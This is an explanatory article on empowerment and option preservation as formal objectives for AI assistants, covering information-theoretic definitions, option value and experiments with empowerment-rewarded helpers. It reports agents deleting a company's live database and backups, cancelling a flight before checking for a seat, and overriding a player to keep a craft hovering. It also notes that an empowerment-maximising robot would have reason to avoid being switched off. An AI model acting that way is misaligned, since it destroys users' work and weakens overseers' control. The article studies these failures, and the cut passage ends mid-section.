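# Human empowerment and option preservation as formal objectives for AI

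## Why would an AI be told to keep people's options open?

Under most proposals for making an AI system safe, the system should find out what people want and then bring it about. A smaller group of researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend, propose instead that an AI should keep or increase people's ability to bring about many different futures, and let people choose among those futures. They have turned this idea into formulas and trained a few assistants on them. The best-known formula measures *empowerment*, a technical term for the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world. This definition does not refer to what the person wants, which makes the approach attractive but also causes most of its problems.

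### Acting on a wrong guess

In 2026 a coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer by itself, was reportedly working on the test system of a company called PocketOS. Its instruction did not confine it to that system, and it deleted the company's live database and backups, disrupting the car-rental firms that depended on them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) lists this among several such cases and tests how agents behave as instructions become vaguer. Agents received 69 kinds of routine maintenance job, such as deleting a stale branch of a code repository. Each job had 32 wordings, which varied in how vague they were but called for the same action. When the instruction named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. This fell to 8.6% when the instruction said something like "the old one"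 and there were several candidates in view. The agents could have asked for clarification, but one combination of model and software did so in 44.5% of all its runs and another in only 1.7%.

Those were fairly modest models running with confirmation prompts switched off, and stronger ones have come out since, so the rates will become outdated, but the guess itself may remain difficult. Its textbook form is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a record of what someone does to infer their reward function, the score they are trying to maximise. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under the common models of how people act.

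*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that an observer can't work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, because behaviour depends on both what the person wants and how they plan. Suppose someone walks to the same door every morning. They may want what is behind it, or they may want what is behind the next door and keep misreading the signs. Both explanations predict the same walk, so watching for another month may not distinguish them, and the observer has to assume something about how the person plans. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and mostly get by, but an AI with a wrong theory of human error can be confidently wrong about what people want.

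People's preferences also change, and an AI can cause some of those changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that training that treats preferences as fixed may reward a system for influencing people in ways they would not truly want. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and finds that each one either tends to cause unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Asking users whether they are happy may not solve this, because *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that optimising for short-term satisfaction can undermine users' power in the long term.

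### A hall, four doors and a robot with the keys

A person is in a hall with four doors, A, B, C and D, each leading to a different room. A robot controls the locks. The person knows which room is behind each door and has to leave through an unlocked one at the end of the day.

If the robot is told to satisfy the person's inferred wishes, it watches them, concludes that they want to reach room B, and makes sure they get there. It may lock the other doors so that they don't have to choose. If they wanted room C, the robot does more harm the more thoroughly it helps. Assistance games, a well-known formal version of this instruction, make the robot more careful. In these games, the robot and the person share one objective, but only the person knows it, and the robot learns about it as they interact. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object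 that this still requires a true objective to exist and to be identifiable.

A robot told instead to increase what the person can do unlocks doors without having to judge which of them matters today. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) motivates this instruction with a drawing much like the hall, in which a robot thinks a person is heading for B when they want C. The remedy is to open both. Opening A and D as well would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. The robot therefore still has to understand something about the person, such as their size, but it doesn't need to know their plans. *AvE* tested the idea on simulated and real users, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends it to language models. However, Du and colleagues found that inferring the person's goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short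 and correct.

A robot told only to avoid reducing what the person can do must not lock an open door, but it may leave the others shut. A robot that never moves would normally comply, so this instruction makes sense mainly as a limit on some other job. For example, the robot may clean the hall, but it may not lock an open door to keep the dirt out.

The papers in this field share some terms for describing such situations. A *state* is how the world is at a given moment, including where the person stands and which doors are unlocked. An *action* is what an agent does in a state, such as opening door B or turning a lock. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions, such as "unlock whichever door the person walks towards". The *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead a calculation covers, and it can greatly affect the result. If the robot's horizon ends tonight, its calculation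 leaves out any loss from door B being locked tomorrow.

*Discounting* multiplies the value of a later outcome by a fixed factor for each step it takes to reach. With a factor of 0.9, a room the person is sure to reach in two steps counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If they have an even chance of reaching it then, it counts as half that, or 0.405.

One *bit* is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so it takes two bits to single out one room of four, three for one of eight, and log₂ *k* for one of *k*. With all four doors unlocked, the person's choice determines which of four rooms they end up in, so the hall offers 2 bits. With two doors unlocked it offers 1 bit. With one door it offers none, because the person's choice makes no difference to which room they end up in. If every door works, the person makes no mistakes, the rooms are the only goals and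 nothing is discounted, then empowerment and the goal-based measure of Heitzig and Potham both reduce to this count. If any of these conditions fails, the two measures differ.

### What waiting is worth

Measuring options in bits leaves out how much each room is worth to the person. Economists account for this with *option value*, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until more is known about what will be wanted. Suppose that tomorrow the person will want either room A or room B, with equal chance, and nobody can tell today which. The right room is worth 10 to them and any other room is worth 0. If the robot permanently locks every door except A today, the person gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, which is 5 on average. Locking every door except B gives the same average. If the robot keeps both doors open, the person finds out tomorrow which room they want, enters it and gets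 10. The option value of keeping both doors open is therefore 10 − 5 = 5.

The robot learns nothing here and doesn't need to, because the person learns and then uses the door. Using the door matters as much as learning, since the person would get none of the 10 if the robot kept both doors open but never let them go through one.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes the same kind of choice with a forest that a country can convert to farmland now or preserve until it knows more about the forest's value. Waiting helps only if there is uncertainty, the step can't be undone, and there is a chance to learn. In the hall, if the robot could unlock B again tomorrow, locking it today would do no harm. If the person will know no more tomorrow than today, they pick blindly between A and B and can expect 5 whatever the robot does.

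So waiting can be worth at most 5 here, and it might be worth less. One reason is that delay can lower the payoff. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the value of learning, given that one waits, from the net value of waiting, and the two differ when delay lowers the payoff. If waiting lowers it by 2, the person ends up with 8, against 3 if they had waited and learned nothing. Learning is still worth 5, but waiting now beats committing by only 3. If waiting lowers the payoff by 6, learning is still worth 5, but the robot should commit today.

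The other reason is that the robot may guess well. If it is 90% sure the person will want A, committing to A is worth 9 on average, and waiting adds at most 1. Part of the disagreement between inferring goals and preserving options is therefore about how good the guess is, how much is lost by waiting, and how hard the step is to reverse.

The rest of the quarrel is about what a measure may assume. To compute an option value one has to know what the person might want, how likely each want is and how much it matters, and that is a good share of the guessing that option preservation was supposed to avoid. Bits require none of it. But then bits and worth can disagree badly, as they do for the same person, who will want A or B tomorrow:

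| Doors left unlocked | Choice in bits | Average worth to the person |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 10 |
| A, B | 1 | 10 |
| A, C | 1 | 5 |
| C, D | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 5 |

Locking doors C and D removes one bit of choice but nothing of value. A person who can open only C and D has more choice, in bits, than a person who can open only A, but is plainly worse off.

Option value depends on both uncertainty and irreversibility, but irreversibility had almost no effect on the agents that Ji and colleagues tested in 2026. The agents did respond to uncertainty, acting in 72.3% of runs when the intended action was worded most clearly and 58.5% when it was worded most vaguely. But they acted in 64.0% of runs when an operation was described as being on a shared live system, where a mistake spreads and is permanent, and in 65.5% when the same operation was described as being on a contained system.

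*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. They cancelled first, then discovered that there was no suitable seat, and left the traveller without a flight. Checking for a seat first would have preserved the original booking with almost no extra effort. The benchmark pairs a task that an agent should carry out with a nearly identical one where it should hold back. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, compared with at most 25% for acting at random. Newer models may well do better.

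Reversibility also helps when an AI understands what its user wants but makes a mistake. In November 2026 a law professor asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. The files were restored because Dropbox still had them, whereas at PocketOS the backups were deleted along with the database. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 documented incidents and concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much an agent does between points of human involvement. The same model can leave its user with more or less power depending on how it is set up.

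### The measures, and the question to put to them

The thought that options are worth having for their own sake is older than AI assistants. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) defend it for organisms and machines alike: other things being equal, it is better to be prepared and to keep one's options open. (Whether more options are always better for people is a matter of dispute.)

The formal proposals fall into a few groups. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* defines empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses, which scores a situation by how much difference the agent's actions could make. Their *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) describes it as counting the options "available and visible" to an organism. Empowering assistants are AI systems trained to increase the empowerment of the person they help, or a stand-in for it that is easier to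 compute. Impact penalties reduce an AI's reward when it changes what remains reachable or achievable, compared with a baseline such as the AI doing nothing. Goal-attainment measures take a set of goals that a person might have and combine the chances that the person would reach each one if they pursued it.

The goal-attainment family is an attempt at a middle course that avoids only part of the inference problem. Heitzig and Potham do not estimate which goal a person really has, but they need a list of possible goals and a model of how people behave when pursuing them. The 2017 result shows that this model cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

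Each of these proposals produces a number, and designers would like to build AI systems that raise it or at least keep it from falling. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that such a formula can distinguish a person who has power from one who only seems to. An assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer to give someone a great deal of influence over things that matter to none of their possible goals, even when it could have let them reach every one of those goals. This is also a practical concern, because if human control slips away through many small and unremarkable transfers, a measure that stays high throughout would be worse than no measure.

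Even with all four doors unlocked, the robot can reduce the person's power in at least three ways. It might have switched the rooms around, so that a person who heads for A always ends up in B. It might be ready to lock any door it disapproves of as soon as the person reaches for it. Or it might talk the person into wanting A. A useful measure of human power would have to score each of these cases below a hall in which the doors lead where the person expects and stay unlocked, and the robot leaves the choice to the person.

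## How does information theory measure a person's influence on the future?

In the hall with four doors, counting the unlocked ones was enough, because every door worked. Real doors stick, lead to the same place or open onto the wrong room, so a general measure of influence has to allow for chance. Klyubin and colleagues proposed one in 2005 by treating the world as a noisy telephone line. An agent puts a message in by choosing a sequence of *n* actions, and gets out whatever its senses register after the last one. Empowerment is the capacity of this line, meaning the most information that could get through it:

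*E* = the maximum of *I*(*A*; *S*) over all ways of choosing *A*

*A* is the action sequence, *S* is what the agent senses *n* steps later, and *I* is their *mutual information*, the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. A "way of choosing" is a probability for each possible sequence. Many later papers use the state of the world instead of what the agent senses. In the hall, both versions give the same result as long as the person can tell the rooms apart.

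### From uncertainty to capacity

Imagine an onlooker who has to guess which room the person will end up in. The onlooker's uncertainty is the *entropy* of the outcome, *H*(*S*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each room and the sum runs over all the rooms. Four equally likely rooms contribute 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits each, which makes 2 bits. If the onlooker then learns which door the person chose, some uncertainty may remain, and this remainder is the conditional entropy *H*(*S* | *A*). Mutual information is the difference:

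*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

Mutual information counts variety in outcomes only to the extent that the person's choice accounts for it. With reliable doors, an onlooker who knows which door the person chose also knows the room, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If every door opened onto a random room, the outcomes would be just as varied, but knowing the door wouldn't reduce the onlooker's 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information would be 2 − 2 = 0.

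Mutual information also depends on habit. A person who takes door A every day generates 0 bits, because the onlooker can predict the room without knowing the door. Someone who takes A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth each generates 1.75 bits. Empowerment removes the effect of habit by taking the maximum over all possible patterns of choice, so both people have 2 bits, because both could have chosen any of the four doors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that the behaviour that reaches this maximum is used only to score a situation and does not predict what the person will do. Effective empowerment leaves out the maximum, and *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses it to measure how much information an agent's actual behaviour carries.

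### Jamming, locking and duplicating doors

Suppose the doors become unreliable, so that each opens onto its own room with probability 0.7 and onto each of the other three with probability 0.1. The doors are all alike in this respect, so the best way of choosing is still to pick each one a quarter of the time. The rooms still come up equally often, and *H*(*S*) is still 2 bits. But knowing the door now leaves some doubt:

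*H*(*S* | *A*) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits

The capacity is therefore 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits. The person still reaches their intended room 70% of the time, but their empowerment has fallen by about two-thirds.

If the robot locks one of four reliable doors, the person can still reach three rooms, and their empowerment drops from 2 bits to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. If the doors are unreliable, locking one lowers it only from 0.64 bits to about 0.54. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore gain about four times as much from unlocking the fourth door when the doors are reliable as when they are unreliable, and in the unreliable case it would gain much more by repairing the doors.

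These figures exclude a locked door from the person's choices. If the person can try the handle, fail and stay in the hall, and staying in the hall counts as an outcome, there are four outcomes again and the score returns to 2 bits. Whether locking a door lowers the score can therefore depend on which outcomes the designer counts.

If all four doors are open but B and D lead to the same room, the person again has three outcomes and 1.58 bits. Klyubin and colleagues treat actions with the same effect as a single action, but whether two effects are the same depends on what the agent can sense. In their example, turning a page with the left or the right hand is the same action if only the visible page matters, but not if the feeling in the hand matters too. In the hall, if B and D lead to separate rooms that look alike, painting one of them red adds 0.42 bits, even though the person can't go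 anywhere new.

Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in a simulated grid with a box in the middle. Every square had the same empowerment when the agent could push the box but not perceive it. When the agent could also perceive the box, the squares near it scored higher, even though the agent could do nothing new. It makes some sense that a person's power grows with what they can see, but this is also one way that irrelevant influence can count as power.

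Counting reachable outcomes works whenever the world is deterministic, meaning each action sequence has exactly one outcome. The actions then determine the outcome, so *H*(*S* | *A*) is zero and only *H*(*S*) remains. Entropy is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can arrange this by picking one sequence for each outcome and choosing among them with equal probability. With *k* outcomes, each has probability 1/*k*, and the entropy is log₂ *k*.

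An early experiment used a maze of 10 × 10 squares, in which an agent could step in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 different sequences, but many of them end in the same place. The agent could reach only 11 places from the worst square and about 46 from the best, so the squares scored between 3.46 and 5.52 bits.

### How far ahead to look

The figures for the hall count only the places a person can reach in one step. Suppose that rooms A and B each have four further doors to rooms of their own, that C and D are dead ends, and that nobody can go back. After two steps the person could be in any of ten places: four beyond A, four beyond B, and C and D. The hall then offers log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. A robot that has to lock the door to either A or C would have no preference if it looked one step ahead, but would lock C if it looked two steps ahead.

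Very short and very long horizons can both give different positions the same score. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a room whose walls are one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the maze can reach every square from every other, so every square scores log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. A robot using this horizon could carry a person to the farthest corner without lowering the person's score.

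Empowerment calculated over a moderate horizon can reflect features of the environment beyond that horizon. In the maze, squares with high five-step empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to all the other squares. But this relationship can fail when something important lies just beyond the horizon, such as a box that the agent is too far away to reach and push.

### Computing it

Noisy worlds usually have no shortcut like counting, so the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence, it computes a score *d*, in bits, that measures how much the sequence's distribution of outcomes differs from the average distribution. It then multiplies each sequence's probability by 2ᵈ, rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and repeats from the scoring step until the result settles.

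In the hall where B and D share a room, each door starts with probability 1/4. Doors A and C each lead to a room that comes up a quarter of the time, so each scores log₂ 4 = 2. Doors B and D lead to a room that comes up half the time, so each scores log₂ 2 = 1. The algorithm multiplies the probabilities of A and C by 4 and those of B and D by 2, then rescales them to 1/3 each for A and C and 1/6 each for B and D. The mutual information rises from 1.5 bits to 1.58 and stays there because all four doors now have the same score.

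The number of sequences makes this calculation impractical in larger worlds. It grows as |*A*|ⁿ, where |*A*| is the number of actions and *n* is the number of steps, so a choice of four doors at each step gives about a million sequences over ten steps and more than a trillion over twenty. As *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains, the algorithm also has to solve each state from scratch, because the answer for one state doesn't help solve neighbouring states. It also needs the probability of every outcome after every sequence, which nobody has for a real home or office.

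Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, estimated mutual information from a record of experience alone, without the list of sequences or the table of probabilities. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*), the uncertainty about the actions minus the uncertainty that remains once the outcome is known. They trained a neural network, the decoder, to estimate the probabilities of the actions an agent took from where it started and where it ended up. Replacing the true probabilities with the decoder's estimates gives a lower bound on the mutual information, which is exact if the estimates are correct. The method then makes the sequences that the decoder can identify more probable, and repeats the process. In worlds small enough for exact computation, it led to the same behaviour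 as the exact values did, and it also worked directly from images.

But the accuracy of the estimate depends on the decoder. Suppose a decoder in the hall with unreliable doors assigns a 97% probability to the person having used the door belonging to the room they are in, when the correct probability is 70%. The bound is then slightly below zero, although the person really has 0.64 bits of empowerment. A low estimate may therefore mean that the person has little influence or that the decoder is overconfident.

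Continuous quantities such as position and speed need a different approximation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the effect of actions as linear, adds noise to the sensor, and divides a limited total strength of action among the directions where it has the clearest effect. Without the noise, a position measured exactly could carry unlimited information, so the number of bits partly depends on how much noise the designer assumes. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) makes such calculations fast enough to use while a machine plans its movements, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) learns estimates over many steps.

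### Fixed plans and reactions

The 2005 definition also assumes open-loop control, in which the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and doesn't adjust it along the way. In closed-loop control, later actions can depend on what has happened so far. An open-loop measure can therefore miss all of a person's influence. Suppose a lobby has two doors, one to the garden and one to the street. Each morning a coin toss decides which is which, and a sign in the lobby shows the result. Someone who must choose "left" or "right" before reading the sign has 0 bits of influence, because either choice leads to the garden half the time. Reading the sign first would let them choose where they end up, which gives them 1 bit.

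*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) defines a closed-loop version of empowerment, called *process empowerment*. It takes the maximum over policies instead of fixed action sequences, and measures how much information the actions and intermediate observations together give about the final state. When nothing is random, process empowerment equals the open-loop value, because the agent can already predict what it will observe.

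The main test placed a simulated robot at one end of a narrow bridge, with a large open area at the other end. Wind sometimes pushed the robot to a random neighbouring square, and falling into the water left it unable to do anything. Open-loop empowerment dipped in the middle of the bridge because many fixed plans ended in the water. A robot that always moved towards higher open-loop empowerment would therefore never cross. Process empowerment rose steadily along the bridge.

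In another test, a simple controller pushed the robot down a hallway and into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Mixing in moves that raised open-loop empowerment steered the robot around it, but this stopped working once random disturbances affected at least 20% of steps, while process empowerment still worked. The tests used small grids, and process empowerment is harder to compute. But open-loop empowerment tends to underestimate people's influence because it leaves out their ability to react to what happens around them, including what an AI does.

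Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that process empowerment can also overstate people's influence, because it counts observations as well as actions. Suppose a guard now takes everyone in the lobby to the garden or the street according to the coin toss, whatever they try to do. The sign still shows them where they will end up, so their process empowerment is still 1 bit, although they have no influence. Tiomkin and colleagues would prefer a version that lets the agent react and counts only the effect of its actions, but they have no ready algorithm for it.

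Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment with *directed information*. At each step, this measure counts only the information that the actions so far provide about the current state beyond what earlier states already revealed. By this definition, the person who can read the sign and choose has 1 bit of empowerment, and the person with the guard has 0.

### Three rules in place of Asimov's laws

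Nothing in the mathematics requires the actions and the senses to belong to the same agent. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, used this freedom to rewrite the best-known rules for robots. Isaac Asimov's laws, from a 1942 story, forbid a robot to harm a person or let one come to harm, require it to obey people unless that would break the first law, and require it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Salge and Polani object that robots cannot apply a word like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. They propose that a robot should instead raise three quantities:

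| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose senses | What it is meant to secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | The person's safety and freedom to act (first law) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | A robot that stays within reach and responds (second law) |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | A robot that stays in working order (third law) |

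In one simulation, a laser beam blocked a person's way but did not affect the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and let them past, and low when the robot stood right beside them, in their way. The robot had a reason to block the beam only when the person was close enough to use the gap.

A robot that tries to raise its own empowerment avoids damage, because a broken robot has no options. It might go to the edge of a cliff to have the option of jumping, but it would not jump, and it would stay away from the edge if it might slip.

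Salge and Polani added transfer empowerment because a robot with only the other two rules might drift away from the person. Transfer empowerment rises when the person's actions affect what the robot senses, either directly or because the robot responds to them reliably. People could then learn how the robot responds to each gesture and use the gestures as commands. However, any consistent response raises the score, including the opposite of what the person meant, so the robot obeys people only after they have learned its responses.

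The rules can conflict. In another simulation, a safety system switched the robot off whenever it was too close to the person. The robot's own empowerment was zero inside that zone, which gave it a reason to stay away. But transfer empowerment was higher at the edge of the zone, where the person could stop the robot by stepping towards it. The person could gain control over the robot's position only by reducing the robot's own control over it.

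If human empowerment always came first, as in Asimov's strict order of priority, the other two rules would never matter, because almost any action changes human empowerment a little. Salge and Polani consider a weighted sum instead. In a dungeon game, a computer-controlled companion using such a sum saved itself first, while the player took minor damage, and then removed both enemies. This breaks Asimov's first law, but keeping the companion may have been in the player's interest.

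They also conjecture that human empowerment alone might be enough over a long horizon, because a robot would keep itself working and responsive if people were going to need it. But at long horizons the calculation becomes impractical and the scores can flatten out. The robot would also have a reason to avoid being switched off whenever it predicted that people would need it later.

With a short horizon, the human rule is best suited to preventing immediate obstruction or injury, such as a fall into a pit. It would count against restrictions that benefit people later, such as environmental policies, an example Salge and Polani give. Which abilities the robot protects also depends on its model of what the person can do and sense. If the model includes only the person's position, the robot will protect their ability to move around, but it could switch off all the lights without lowering their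 score.

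## Can an assistant help people by raising their empowerment, without knowing their goals?

Calculating empowerment exactly is too slow for an assistant that has to learn while a person is using it. Researchers have mostly rewarded such assistants for something easier to compute, then checked whether real or simulated people got more done. These substitutes are based on different definitions of influence, so a good result for one may not hold for empowerment itself.

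### Rewarding the spread of outcomes

Du and colleagues built what they believe was the first assistant of this kind to help real people. Its reward was a sum:

reward = *R* + *c* × *E*

*R* covers duties that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. *E* estimates the person's empowerment, and *c* sets how much *E* counts. To compute *E* quickly, the program simulates several futures from the current state using random actions and takes the variance of their final states.

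Variance can be higher when a person has fewer options. Two rooms ten metres apart along a corridor have a variance of 25, while four rooms spaced one metre apart have a variance of 1.25, although four rooms offer two bits of choice and two rooms offer only one. Variance also includes spread caused by chance, so gusts of wind would raise the score. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that noise is small and the same everywhere.

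The first experiment compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid. Heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person who always moved straight towards a goal square. A robot could move the blocks but could not see the goal. One version of the robot kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it as the person moved. Another tried to raise the person's empowerment, which it estimated from 1,000 simulated futures, either by counting the different final states or by taking their variance. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

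| Robot's method | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Inference, two candidate goals, true one missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Inference, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Counting final states | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
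| Variance of final states | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Inference failed when the robot put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no new evidence, and the trial timed out after 1,000 steps. A real person would probably have pointed or complained, so inference may fail less badly outside the grid than it did in this comparison. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, because a robot that then switched to raising empowerment would have moved the block away.

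Goal inference has also improved since 2020. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) helps people steer a robot by using a particle filter, which tracks many guesses about the user's goal and reweights them as evidence comes in. Of the 12 users, 11 preferred this method to two other kinds of assistance and to steering the robot alone.

Du and colleagues' study with real people used Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program received the player's last 20 commands but not the position of the flags, and it could replace a command it rated much worse than the best available. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one whose reward included the variance bonus. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the copilot that had the bonus.

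It is less clear whether the bonus gave people more control. Players agreed that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control over the craft higher (4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Players commented that the craft was steadier but that they had less control over the sideways thrusters.

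Tests with simulated pilots give mixed evidence that the copilot helps by giving the pilot more influence. With a pilot that gave the wrong command 30% of the time, successful landings rose from 8.5% to 30.7%, which fits the idea that a steadier craft is easier to control. But landings also rose, from 5.9% to 9.7%, with a pilot that never touched the controls. Extra influence is no use to a pilot that does nothing, so the copilot must have flown better. The pilot and copilot steer the same craft, and the bonus rewarded keeping many places within the craft's reach, whoever was steering.

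The weight *c* also mattered a great deal. When it was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft can go in more directions in the air than after landing, so the copilot had an incentive to prevent the landing the player was attempting.

### Leaving someone more choice

Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator to try out futures. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. They rewarded it for the choice available to another agent, the leader, and defined choice in three ways. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader might be in after *n* steps. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of those states, so unlikely ones count for less. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

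All three depend on how the leader actually behaves, not on a maximum over possible behaviour. Entropic choice is therefore close to effective empowerment, but it doesn't subtract the variation caused by chance, so the two are equal only if nothing in the world is random. The helper could also make the leader's future more varied just by moving unpredictably, so the formula treats the helper's actions as known.

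Two small grids show how much the result depends on how far ahead the helper looks. In one, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to stand there when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choice. With a short horizon and little weight on the future, the helper did nothing useful, and the leader never reached the apple.

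In the other grid, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage, where the leader could get it without help. With a short horizon and more weight on the future, the helper stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. A dead end offers few next moves, so the helper preserved the leader's options by blocking its way to the apple. With a longer horizon, the helper stayed out of the way. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried Du and colleagues' method with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. That method opened the door in the first grid only at 3 steps and left the passage clear in the second only at 1, so none of these horizons worked in both grids.

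In larger games the helper used immediate choice, the measure that takes the least computation. In one game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. A helper rewarded for the leader's choice did about as well as one rewarded for the leader's apples. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for the leader's choice protected it from pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect the reason is that choice changes at every step, which gives the helpers constant feedback, whereas a penalty for being caught comes only occasionally.

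The leaders were simulated, so the experiments could read their action probabilities directly from their programs, which nobody can do with a person. Immediate choice is also an odd measure of power, because a leader that is almost certain to take one particular action scores close to zero, while one choosing among several equally good actions scores high.

### Rewarding influence that people use

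Both of those methods can mistake randomness for influence. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants on effective empowerment itself, summed over the whole interaction:

*E* = the average of Σ γᵗ *I*(*a*; *s*⁺ | *s*)

Here *s* is the state at step *t*, *a* is the person's action at that step, and *s*⁺ is the state at a later step picked at random, with nearer steps more likely. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead that later step tends to be, which is about ten steps on average when γ is 0.9. γ also discounts influence at later steps.

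To estimate this quantity, Myers and colleagues used contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. The network receives a situation, the person's action and several possible later states, and learns to give a higher score to the state that really followed. A companion network learns the same task without access to the person's action. The difference between their scores estimates this ratio:

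log [ probability of *s*⁺ given the situation and the action ÷ probability of *s*⁺ given the situation alone ]

The assistant receives this number as its reward. If a person in the hall with four reliable doors uses each door equally often, the probability of room B is 1/4 when the action is unknown and 1 given that the person opened door B. The assistant therefore receives log₂ 4 = 2 bits when the person opens door B. If the person opens B every day, the assistant receives nothing.

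Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and what people want. In their model, the person's average reward over all the goals they might have is at least

(*e*/β) × √*E*

where *e* ≈ 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. The proof assumes that every state is reachable, that the person's choices follow a standard model of noisy rationality, and that γ is close enough to 1. It also assumes that every pattern of rewards over the states of the world is equally likely. This last assumption does a lot of work. In a hospital, it would give a state in which someone has moved the kettle by a centimetre the same standing as a state in which the patient recovers.

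Even where the assumptions hold, the result is a lower bound on an average over possible goals. An assistant can raise that bound while making a person's actual goal harder to achieve. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with far fewer options for their holidays. The couple don't want an assistant to hinder that decision.

Their method did well in simulations. With two blocks in Du and colleagues' grid, it eventually matched the earlier method, although it learned more slowly. With larger numbers of blocks it was clearly better, and the earlier method did worse than random moves. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, it helped a program that imitated human players, and earned the highest score in all three kitchens:

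| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred the person's reward barely beat random moves in one kitchen, tied with them in another and did much worse in the third. The results show that the new method was good at these games, but they are weak evidence of how it would compare with a goal-inference method that worked.

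In one kitchen, the assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was almost full. It followed the person's lead rather than doing the most efficient thing, which is roughly what you would hope for from such a reward. None of these tests involved real people, and the method requires observing the person's actions, which may be hard outside a game. The method also accounts for only one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues trained assistants in a similar way in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), and bystanders often lost influence.

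The hall shows how these rewards differ from empowerment. In the table, "varies" means that the person picks each door equally often.

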